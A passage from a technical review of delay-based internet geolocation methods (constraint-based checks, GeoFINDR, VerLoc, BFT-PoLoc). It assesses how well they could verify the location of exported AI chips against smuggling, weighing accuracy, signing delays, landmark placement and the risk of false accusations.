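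Their objection to converting delay into distance was weaker. They argued that cables never follow the great circle, and that two machines in the same city can be hundreds of milliseconds apart if their networks connect on another continent. Both statements are true, but a detour makes the distance limit less useful without making it false. The objection does apply to methods that infer a minimum or most likely distance from delay.

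Pings are much better at refuting a declared location than at confirming one. Dowling and colleagues, for example, describe an address that other databases placed in Mauritius, although it answered landmarks in the United Kingdom in less than 1 ms. That reply time rules out Mauritius without any separate record of the server's location. But if a geofeed gives Lyon and the fastest reply takes 12 ms, to a landmark in Paris, the server could also be in Geneva, Milan or Frankfurt, so the measurement is not enough to count the geofeed as correct.

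IPinfo's *Trust-Based vs. Evidence-Based Geolocation* defends measurement by arguing that few of the internet's more than 70,000 networks maintain their geofeeds carefully and that some operators lie. This is a good reason to check declared locations, but it doesn't show how accurate IPinfo's own locations are when no landmark is close. The company has said it would welcome an independent academic benchmark. The 2026 workshop that ACM SIGCOMM hosted on the subject could help produce one, though one of its two chairs works for IPinfo and is named on the slides of the disputed talk. A convincing benchmark would need targets whose locations are known without relying on geofeeds or pings, such as servers the researchers installed themselves.

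## Verifying the location of cloud servers and volunteer-run nodes

A company that rents cloud servers may have a contract requiring its data to stay in France, while its provider could save money by moving the data elsewhere. *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty* (Peterson, Gondree and Beverly, 2011) described the problem as establishing both that stored data is authentic and where it is. Some volunteer-run networks have a similar problem because they reward members, or plan to, for running machines in places that have few.

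Operators of cloud servers and volunteer-run nodes declare a location in advance, and the checker tests whether the measurements fit it. The checker can choose landmarks around the declared place instead of searching the world, but the operator may benefit from a wrong result. Studies have found that dishonest operators can distort delay-based estimates, and that more elaborate delay models tend to be more vulnerable to this.

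Weinberg and colleagues included an "uncertain" verdict between "credible" and "false" because confirming a location claim is harder than refuting it. Systems that give only a yes or a no can approve a wrong location (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject).

### Three landmarks around the claimed place

Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot designed an early check of this kind, client presence verification, for websites that want to know whether a visitor is where they say they are. Abdou and van Oorschot (2018), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet*, summarise how it works:

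1. The website picks three landmarks, A, B and C, that form a triangle around the claimed location. Their clocks are synchronized.
2. Each landmark sends a timestamp to the visitor's browser, which forwards it to the other two. This gives six delays, such as A to visitor to B.
3. For each pair of landmarks, the method keeps the faster direction. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the one-way delays between the visitor and each landmark, the three remaining measurements give *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *c*, which is enough to solve for all three.
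4. The landmarks also measure the direct delays between themselves: *x* between A and B, *y* between B and C, and *z* between A and C. The method accepts the claim if

area(*x*, *a*, *b*) + area(*y*, *b*, *c*) + area(*z*, *c*, *a*) ≤ area(*x*, *y*, *z*) + *ε*

where each area is that of a triangle whose sides are the delays in milliseconds.

A point inside a triangle divides it into three smaller triangles whose areas add up to the original's, while for a point outside, the three areas add up to more. Suppose the landmarks are all 10 ms apart, so their triangle has an area of 43.3. A visitor at the centre with perfectly direct connections is 5.8 ms from each landmark, and the three small areas add up to 43.3. For a visitor at the mirror image of one landmark across the opposite edge, they add up to 130. The allowance *ε* covers the delay added by the visitor's own access line. If that line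 adds 1 ms to each measurement, the sum for the central visitor rises to 68.5, so *ε* must be at least 25.2 to avoid wrongly rejecting that visitor.

This method does not convert delay into distance, so it avoids errors from an inaccurate bestline. However, it cannot show where in the triangle the visitor is.

The researchers tested it on 80 PlanetLab machines in North America, using 34 triangles, each with the same area as a circle 100 to 400 km in radius. With 600 rounds of measurement per visitor, the false accept rate was 1.0% and the false reject rate was 2.0%. With ten rounds, the rates were 2.1% and 4.1%. These rates exclude machines inside a triangle but close to one of its sides, which are the hardest to classify.

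Even with such low error rates, most rejections can be wrong when few visitors lie. If 10 of 1,000 visitors give a false location, the method would catch nearly all of them but also reject about 20 honest visitors, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

A related method, server location verification, checks whether a server is inside the circle whose diameter joins two landmarks. In about 200 PlanetLab experiments, half with false claims, it had no false accepts and a false-reject rate of 2.4%. Because only about 100 claims were false, the true false-accept rate could be as high as 3%.

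### Cloud data

In 2013, Gondree and Peterson adapted the constraint-based method to data stored in the cloud and called the result constraint-based data geolocation. Their landmarks were PlanetLab servers, which pinged one another to calibrate and then pinged the server that held the data. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) reports a median error of 166 km for the method, with 90% of errors below 626 km. According to the same paper, the method fitted its delay–distance line by ordinary regression, which underestimates many distances.

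Jaiswal and Kumar (2016) refined the method in *IGOD*. They also used PlanetLab, but fitted the line to the smallest delays, as the 2004 method did, and timed file transfers instead of pings. A file transfer includes the delay inside the provider's network, which a ping can miss if equipment at the edge of that network answers it. Their algorithm picks three widely spaced landmarks in the area where the server seems to be, computes a smaller area, and repeats this until the area is small enough. Ider and Laurent report an average error of 88.5 km, with far fewer landmarks than the 2013 method needed.

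Neither method has a rule for cases where the discs have no common area. This matters to a customer checking a contract, because an empty intersection could mean either a false claim or a bad calibration.

Both methods also rely on the provider being "economically rational", meaning it might move data to a cheaper place but would not pay to keep a second copy. Ider and Laurent consider this unrealistic, since cloud companies routinely keep several copies of data and can run several copies of a server. They argue that customers should instead locate the machine that processes the data, because the data is decrypted there.

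### GeoFINDR

GeoFINDR, Ider and Laurent's own system, runs inside the customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The virtual machine pings the landmarks, which are RIPE Atlas anchors, so each delay includes the provider's internal network. The system works in five steps:

1. It selects about 15 well-spread anchors around the declared location, widening the search if there are too few.
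2. The virtual machine pings them.
3. It looks for other anchors whose own delays to the selected ones are within a set percentage of the virtual machine's, such as 15% or 35%. It keeps those that match most often.
4. It pings the matching anchors and calculates a weighted average of their positions.
5. If the result is more than 100 km from the starting point, it begins again from there.

The third step resembles GeoPing, which also searched for known machines with a similar set of delays. Because GeoFINDR averages several matches, it can return a point between them. It always returns a location, even when the circles have no common overlap, because it calculates the position that fits them with the smallest squared error. The size of that error indicates how good the estimate is, so a customer who ignores it could mistake a poor fit for a reliable answer.

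The test used one computer on a campus in Évry, 25 km south of Paris, in place of a virtual machine in a data centre. The researchers declared its true location and 23 false ones, from Paris to Melbourne. They then repeated the test without the anchors in the Paris area, so the nearest were in Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 km away.

| | With Paris anchors | Without Paris anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Error, true declaration | 22 km | 304 km |
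| Average error, false declarations | 22 km | 164 km |
| Time taken, true declaration | 34 s | 397 s |

The 22 km error is about the distance from the campus to Paris, so the system had probably found the cluster of anchors there. The error was consistent across the 24 declarations, which shows that the starting point hardly matters when anchors are close. All 24 runs located the same computer, so they don't measure how accurate the system would be elsewhere.

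The second column is more worrying because it shows that an honest provider could be wrongly accused. GeoFINDR treats a declared location as false if it is farther from the estimated location than a set tolerance, here 100 km. Without the Paris anchors, the estimate for the true declaration was 304 km off, so the declaration would have been classed as false. Ider and Laurent recommend a larger tolerance where landmarks are sparse, but that also lets a provider move the machine farther without detection.

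The results also depend on the settings, which the researchers tuned on the same computer. When they accepted anchors whose delays differed from the target's by up to 105%, the average error rose to 4,251 km.

Ider and Laurent say they obtained their results while the provider was lying, but the only lie in the test was a false starting location. The computer and the network behaved normally. Ider and Laurent leave tampering and private networks for future work, so their paper gives no false-accept rate for a provider that actively interferes.

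### VerLoc's randomly paired nodes

All the methods so far rely on trusted landmarks. In a network that anyone can join, an operator who lies about a machine's location may also run some of the machines that check it. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) proposes a system in which every node (a machine in the network) is both a target and a landmark, and none is trusted in advance. Kohls and Diaz built it for networks such as Nym, which relays traffic through several machines to hide who is communicating with whom. Such a network is harder to monitor if those machines are in different countries.

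The main safeguard is random pairing. Nodes first publish their addresses and claimed locations. The network then generates a random number that determines which nodes measure each other, so operators can't choose who measures their nodes. Each node draws 50 others and is also drawn by others, so in a network of 1,000 it has about 98 partners on average. If 20% of the network is dishonest, roughly 20% of a node's partners will be too. Each node in a pair sends the other 200 pings and publishes the smallest RTT. Every ping contains a random number that the reply must repeat, so a node can't answer before the ping arrives.

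Anyone can then compute three results from the published data:

- **An estimated location.** VerLoc uses one curve for the whole internet to convert each delay into its most likely distance. It then finds the point that minimises √(Σ(*Δ*ⱼ*ω*ⱼ)²/*R*), where *R* is the number of partners, *Δ*ⱼ is the gap between the point's distance to partner *j* and the distance the delay implies, and *ω*ⱼ is a weight for the noise at that distance.
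- **A country.** It intersects discs based on the fibre limit, scores a grid of points inside the common area, and picks the country with the highest total.
- **A confidence score.** This is the share of partners for which both delays imply a plausible speed, given the claimed locations. VerLoc rejects a node whose score is below 0.2. The threshold is low because even an honest node usually fails with more than half of its partners.

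VerLoc pairs nodes at random because favouring nearby partners would let an operator influence the choice. This reduces accuracy, so VerLoc relies on having many partners instead.

Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 nodes in 15 European countries. When all nodes were honest, the median error was 103 km and VerLoc identified the right country for 92% of nodes. They then gave a growing share of nodes false locations in other countries and let those nodes cooperate.

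| Nodes with false claims | Honest nodes verified | Honest nodes with too low a score | False claims verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 of 950 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 627 of 800 | 23 | 0 |
| 30% | 476 of 700 | 105 | 3 |
| 35% | 401 of 650 | 151 | 3 |

Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc withstands up to about 20% dishonest nodes. At that level it keeps false claims out, but it verifies only 78% of the honest nodes. Most of the other honest nodes had an acceptable score, so VerLoc must have placed them in the wrong country. The 20% limit is also a share of nodes, not of operators, so it gives little protection if one operator can cheaply add hundreds of machines.

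A simplified version of VerLoc ran on the real Nym network. For 943 European nodes, the median error was 60 km and the mean was 178 km, so a minority of estimates were far off. The researchers measured these errors from the centre of the town that each operator had reported, which is the kind of claim VerLoc is supposed to check. Some large errors could therefore come from false or careless reports, and a false report that happened to fit the measured delays would count as a success.

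The confidence scores were also much lower than in the simulation, where VerLoc accepted about 95% of nodes. On the real network, a third of nodes scored below the threshold, even though the researchers had loosened the test for plausible speeds. They did not expect anyone to be manipulating the measurements, so if Nym had used the score to exclude nodes, it would probably have expelled many honest operators.

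### BFT-PoLoc's distance bound

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that calculates how far a target could be from its claimed location, rather than estimating where it is. The system can do this even if some of the landmarks deliberately report false measurements. All the researchers worked at Witness Chain, a company that builds location checks for blockchain networks.

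Landmarks within 2,000 km of the claimed location exchange signed messages with the target and convert the smallest RTT into a maximum distance *d*. If a landmark is *D* km from the claimed location, the target can be at most

*R* = √(*d*² − *D*² sin² *α*) − *D* cos *α*

from that location in a given direction, where *α* is 0° for directly away from the landmark and 180° for directly towards it. With honest landmarks, the smallest *R* in each direction is the true limit. If some may be dishonest, the protocol ignores as many of the smallest values as there could be liars and uses the next one. The final bound is the largest result over all directions.

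Suppose four landmarks are 300 km north, south, east and west of the claimed location, and each places the target at most 500 km from itself. If all four are honest, the target is within 241 km of the claimed location. In any given direction, each landmark's limit caps how far the target can be from that location. To allow for one dishonest landmark, the protocol must ignore the smallest cap in every direction, which raises the overall bound to 400 km.

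Sheng and colleagues prove that the target can't be outside the bound, whatever it does, if the share of dishonest landmarks is below a set level and no honest landmark underestimates its distance to the target. Calibrated methods have repeatedly failed to meet the second condition. BFT-PoLoc replaces the straight bestline with a curve through the farthest machines seen at each delay, which gives smaller distances. In a comparison on the same targets, 95% had a bound under 1,000 km with this curve, about 85% with the bestline and 67% with the fibre limit. The comparison treats a smaller bound as better and doesn't report how often the curve underestimated the distance.

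The main test used 450 RIPE Atlas probes in the United States as honest targets. The landmarks were either cloud servers in North America or, for the largest set, other RIPE Atlas machines.

| Landmarks | Bound under 100 km | Bound under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

Another 206 probes in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico claimed to be in the mainland United States, and all had bounds above 1,000 km. Sheng and colleagues therefore set 1,000 km as the limit for accepting a claim. With this limit, they accepted no false claims, and rejected 5% of true claims with 450 landmarks or 15% with 37. They chose the limit after seeing these results, so the zero false-accept rate is weak evidence of how it would perform on new targets. The limit also can't show which side of a nearby border a server is on. A server in Toronto could easily pass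 while claiming to be in Buffalo, about 100 km away.

The signatures are an advantage over ordinary pings because a VPN server can answer a ping itself, but only the holder of the target's private key can sign a reply. The measured time therefore includes the whole path to the key. In a small trial with eight targets in Europe and South America, using a VPN server in the United States made the bounds larger. A signature identifies a particular machine only if the key can't leave that machine, which authenticated chips are meant to ensure.

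The full system tolerated far fewer dishonest landmarks than the theory might suggest. In simulations, the calibration stayed about 95% accurate as long as most landmarks were honest. With 450 landmarks, the researchers report that the full system withstands up to 2% dishonest ones, or nine machines, with 12% of targets misclassified. They found that it could tolerate more, perhaps 10%, if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the direction with the largest bound. But this removes the guarantee in the direction where the landmarks constrain the target least, so a target that is actually in that direction could pass.

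## What the evidence means for locating AI accelerators

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each step. Several researchers have therefore proposed having the chips answer timed messages to help show where they are.

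### The proposals

Most of these proposals build on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.) The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server in a known place opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge.
2. The chip signs its response with a private key that no other chip has.
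3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts this time into a maximum distance.

For the last step, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies on the networking literature, citing the 2004 method, Octant, Spotter, VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc. The paper leaves open how accurate the check would be in and around countries under export controls, how often it would flag honest owners, and whether it would work for millions of chips.

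*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists location verification among the checks that the American government could introduce within about a year. It puts the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The landmark figure matches an IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

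Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses communication delays among other data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool, but it gave no start date. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee in March 2026. In November, Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill, with timed messages as one of several permitted methods.

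The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A congressman who co-sponsored the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Timing signed replies from AI chips is new, but researchers have been testing ways to turn delay into distance for more than twenty years, and many of their findings apply to chips.

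Brass and Aarne distinguish between finding a chip that could be anywhere and showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. The second task is much easier, because a single disc around a landmark is enough if it doesn't reach any restricted country.

### Singapore and Hainan

Suppose an owner says a chip is in Southeast Asia, and a regulator wants to be sure it isn't in China. Apart from outposts on disputed islands and reefs, the closest part of China to Singapore is the south coast of Hainan, around Sanya. Sanya is about 1,980 km from Singapore, so a signal in fibre needs at least 19.8 ms to get there and back.

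If the chip returns a correctly signed reply to a Singapore landmark in 12 ms, it is within 1,200 km and can't be in Sanya. A reply in 19.5 ms would also rule out Sanya, but only by 30 km. That margin disappears if signals in fibre travel at 204 km per millisecond instead of 200. The regulator should therefore want a time clearly below the threshold, such as 18 ms.

A reply in 25 ms puts the chip within 2,500 km of Singapore but doesn't show where in that range it is. The chip could be in Sanya with an unusually direct connection, or in Singapore itself with a badly routed one. It could also be in Bangkok, about 1,430 km from Singapore, from which a typical round trip would take 30 ms.

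These times don't include any delay at the chip's end. In practice, the chip has to sign its response, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated design document with the same title as the 2024 paper, explains that an ordinary processor in the same server has to run the protocol and pass on the signed messages. The landmark can't avoid this delay by timing a plain ping, because that would locate whatever machine answered it.

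If signing and relaying take 5 ms, they add 500 km to every distance limit. A chip in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, would typically answer a plain ping in 19 ms, which is just fast enough to rule out Sanya, but its signed reply would take 24 ms, which is too slow.

The regulator could subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time the chip could need. Suppose it subtracts 5 ms and a chip in Sanya signs in 2 ms. If the network takes 22 ms, the total is 24 ms. Subtracting 5 ms leaves 19 ms, which gives a distance limit of 1,900 km and wrongly clears the chip.

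The same calculation shows how large an area a landmark can cover. Typical internet delays are about 2.1 times the minimum possible over fibre, so a landmark can usually clear a chip only if it is less than half as far away as the nearest restricted place. The table applies this to four cities, using approximate distances.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Signed reply must take less than | Can usually clear chips within | With 5 ms of signing |
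|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Sanya, 1,980 km | 19.8 ms | 940 km | 700 km |
| Osaka | north-east China, 960 km | 9.6 ms | 460 km | 220 km |
| Taipei | mainland China, 170 km | 1.7 ms | 80 km | none |
| Seoul | North Korea, 40 km | 0.4 ms | 20 km | none |

A few milliseconds of signing time are a minor problem in Singapore but make the check useless in Taipei and Seoul, no matter how many landmarks those cities have. Near a border, measuring signing time precisely matters more than the choice of algorithm.

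Brass and Aarne worked through a similar case for Osaka, using real delays between data centres. A chip in Tokyo, about 400 km away, would have an RTT of 9.33 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka. They correctly conclude that the chip could not plausibly be in China, but the closest corner of China, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is less than 30 km beyond that limit. If signing added five milliseconds, the limit would increase to 1,433 km and include part of China, so the Tokyo chip would no longer pass. They used average delays, so using the smallest of many measurements would leave a larger margin.

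A chip in Shanghai would have a round-trip time of about 48.5 ms to the landmark, which limits its distance from the landmark to 4,848 km. A measurement from this landmark can't rule out China, and Brass and Aarne recommend further investigation.

They also consider a stricter rule based on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no connection can exceed. The threshold for Sanya would fall to 13.2 ms, and the limit for the Tokyo chip would grow to 1,400 km, far enough to include Shanghai. From their experiments with real ping times, they expect this rule would often fail to clear chips close to a landmark, perhaps more than half the time.

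### Fibre limits for verdicts, calibrated limits for leads

In the worldwide test on volunteers' computers, the plain discs of the 2004 method contained the target far more often than the regions from more detailed models did. This result favours the anti-smuggling proposals, because they need only a disc. A detour or queue in the network makes the disc larger, so the regulator clears fewer chips but doesn't clear any wrongly.

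This protection depends on using the fibre limit. Calibrated limits are more useful because they are smaller, but they can be shorter than the true distance. The design document proposes a curve like BFT-PoLoc's, placed so that about 95% of the calibration measurements fall below it. The other 5% come from machines farther away than the curve allows. BFT-PoLoc can ignore some of the smallest limits, but 5% is still a high rate for a system that may lead to accusations.

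The effect of underestimating distance depends on the question being asked. Suppose the Singapore landmark has a bestline with a slope of 0.015 ms per km and an intercept of 2 ms. A 25 ms reply would then give a distance limit of 1,533 km, which excludes Sanya. But a chip in Sanya could physically reply in 25 ms, so relying on the calibrated limit could mean clearing a smuggled chip.

The regulator might instead ask whether a chip is in the data centre where its owner registered it. Suppose that data centre is in Bangkok and has an unusually direct connection to Singapore, with an RTT of 20 ms. The same bestline would place the chip within 1,200 km of Singapore. Bangkok is farther away than that, so an honest owner would appear to have lied.

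The fibre limit avoids both errors for accurately timed signals that travel by cable. A regulator could therefore base every verdict on the fibre limit and use calibrated estimates only to decide which sites to inspect first. Ye and colleagues divided the work this way for internet scanners.

### Landmarks close to the chips

Accuracy depends mainly on how close the nearest landmark is, so the regulator should spend its money on servers close to the data centres. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing them in or near the main data-centre hubs.

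Suppose a landmark is 20 km from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. At the typical ratio, the network delay is about 0.4 ms. Even with 5 ms of signing time, the distance limit is about 540 km, and China is much farther away. A regulator with this landmark does not need bestlines, probabilities or intersecting discs. One or two more landmarks would still help in case the first has a faulty clock or its position was recorded incorrectly.

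Most of the studies with the best results took place in Europe and North America, and the public measurement networks are much sparser elsewhere. But much of the concern about smuggling involves Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion.

New landmarks can make up for a shortage of servers, but they can't make the routes between them more direct. Brass and Aarne give average delays of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A distance limit based on 356 ms covers the whole Earth. The design document warns that in countries with less developed networks, providers may send even domestic traffic abroad and back. The delay can then be long even between a data centre and a landmark in the same city. The regulator has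 to measure these routes before choosing a landmark's site, and may need a landmark on the same provider's network as the chips.

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, with a few for each continent far from the restricted countries and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia. That number seems reasonable for showing that a chip in a place like Australia is not in China. It is probably too low where the landmark has to be within tens of kilometres of the chip, and the later estimate of 100 to 500 servers is more realistic.

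### Three verdicts

When a chip replies slowly, the regulator can't tell whether it has been smuggled. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a restricted location whenever the measurements can't rule that out. With only the Singapore landmark, this rule would count most chips legitimately located in Bangkok as smuggled.

A check on chips therefore needs three outcomes, as in the study of VPN servers:

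- Cleared: the limit from at least one landmark doesn't reach any restricted country.
- Refuted: the chip can't be where its owner says it is. For example, a chip that its owner registered in Kuala Lumpur might answer a landmark in Tokyo in 20 ms. It must be within 2,000 km of Tokyo, and Kuala Lumpur is more than 5,000 km away.
- Uncertain: the measurements fit both the registered site and a restricted country.

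The check will usually leave a smuggled chip's claimed location uncertain rather than refute it. If a chip is claimed to be in Singapore but is in Sanya, no reply to a landmark in Singapore can prove that, because a chip in Singapore can also reply slowly. Proof would require a fast reply to a landmark near Sanya. The check therefore gives investigators a list of chips to look into, most of which may not have been smuggled.

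The design document proposes repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. This would remove errors caused by brief congestion but not those caused by permanent detours. Measuring from another landmark with a better route might resolve those cases, or an inspector could visit the site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay checks continuously and using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

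A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion. In Tavenner's interview, one of its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, says that only physical inspections and delay checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to qualify. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. But Feldgoise says that delay checks have serious limitations, and the simulations can't replace a field trial. The cost of a real system would depend heavily on how many undiverted chips it couldn't verify, since each might need an inspection.

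### Comparing chips at the same site

AI chips have an advantage over most earlier targets because an owner usually keeps many of them in one building. A regulator could compare the chips' replies, much as Weinberg and colleagues compared the regions for 20 VPN servers that probably shared a data centre.

Suppose an owner lists 1,000 chips at one address in Kuala Lumpur. Their replies to a Singapore landmark should take about the same time, because the messages follow the same route. If the fastest reply from each of 960 chips takes 11 to 12 ms, but the fastest from each of the other 40 takes 28 ms, those 40 may be somewhere else. This comparison doesn't require converting delay into distance, and the signing time hardly matters if the chips are all the same model. The slower replies could still have an innocent explanation, such as a different network connection for part of the building.

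Agreement between the chips proves less. A detour outside the building affects all 1,000 replies equally, so they amount to one independent measurement of the route. The chips would also agree if the owner had moved all of them together. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for changes from earlier measurements, which could reveal such a move, but a change of internet provider could have the same effect.

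Chips could also time messages to one another. A message and its reply should take well under 0.1 ms between two chips in the same building, which would show that they are within 10 km of each other. An inspector who had seen one of the chips would then know roughly where the others were. But if each signed reply took 5 ms, the limit would be 500 km, and the chips could be in different countries.

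### Figures that don't carry over

The design document cites VerLoc's median error of less than 100 km to support its claim of country-level accuracy. That median doesn't show how large the errors were for the other half of the targets, and it was measured in Europe, where landmarks are plentiful. The document also says that BFT-PoLoc achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks, but fewer than half of the targets in that test had a bound under 100 km.

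Median errors from well-connected academic networks are even less useful as a guide. According to the design document, accuracy in the countries where chips may legally go still needs testing. The important figures would be the share of diverted chips that the system wrongly clears and the share of other chips that it clears, and neither can be calculated from a median error.

Claims that geolocation can identify a city or a building don't carry over to AI accelerators either. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators might one day detect large clusters of chips, but say this would be impractical unless locations were accurate to within several kilometres. They also cite recent algorithms with median errors under 10 km when landmarks are very well placed. But the 2023 replication could not reproduce the earlier claim of street-level accuracy.

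CSET estimates that the check can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. Even this accuracy would require a nearby landmark and almost no uncertainty about the signing time.

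Results for targets that didn't cooperate are a poor guide for different reasons. A chip that runs the protocol answers directly, which removes the errors that indirect timing could cause for VPN servers. The share of false location claims doesn't apply to chips either, because VPN companies had a commercial reason to advertise servers in many countries and little risk of punishment. Chip owners have different incentives, and their rate of false claims could be much higher or lower.

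### Easier and harder than earlier targets

Chips are easier to measure than an unknown computer. They stay in the same racks for months or years, so a landmark can collect thousands of replies and keep the fastest. Data centres also lack the slow household connections that added delay in some earlier tests. The regulator can build dedicated landmarks instead of relying on volunteers' devices, which may have moved. The design document recommends putting these landmarks in data centres with direct connections to internet providers, because private long-distance networks can add delay.

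Other differences make the task harder. Smugglers have more at stake than most of the operators in earlier studies, and may try to tamper with the delays or extract a chip's key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) regard key extraction as the main security issue.

A false accusation could also do serious harm. Brass and Aarne discuss chips that would slow down or stop working if the regulator couldn't verify their location. If a provider rerouted its traffic, a badly designed rule could shut down a compliant data centre and everything its customers were running there. The design document would allow such automatic penalties only after thorough testing.

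Some chips won't reply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check works only once a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't detect a chip that disappears during shipping or from a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues ask how it could work in data centres that are cut off from the internet for security. The earlier studies mostly left out machines that didn't reply, but a regulator can't ignore chips that don't reply, because a smuggler could keep a chip offline.

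Chips that belong to honest owners also often stop answering. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 450 replacements a year, and each removed chip would stop answering. The design document would require owners to report chips that they resell or retire, so the regulator would have to follow up only the unreported ones. It would need records or an inspection to find out what had happened to those chips, because there would be no delay to measure.
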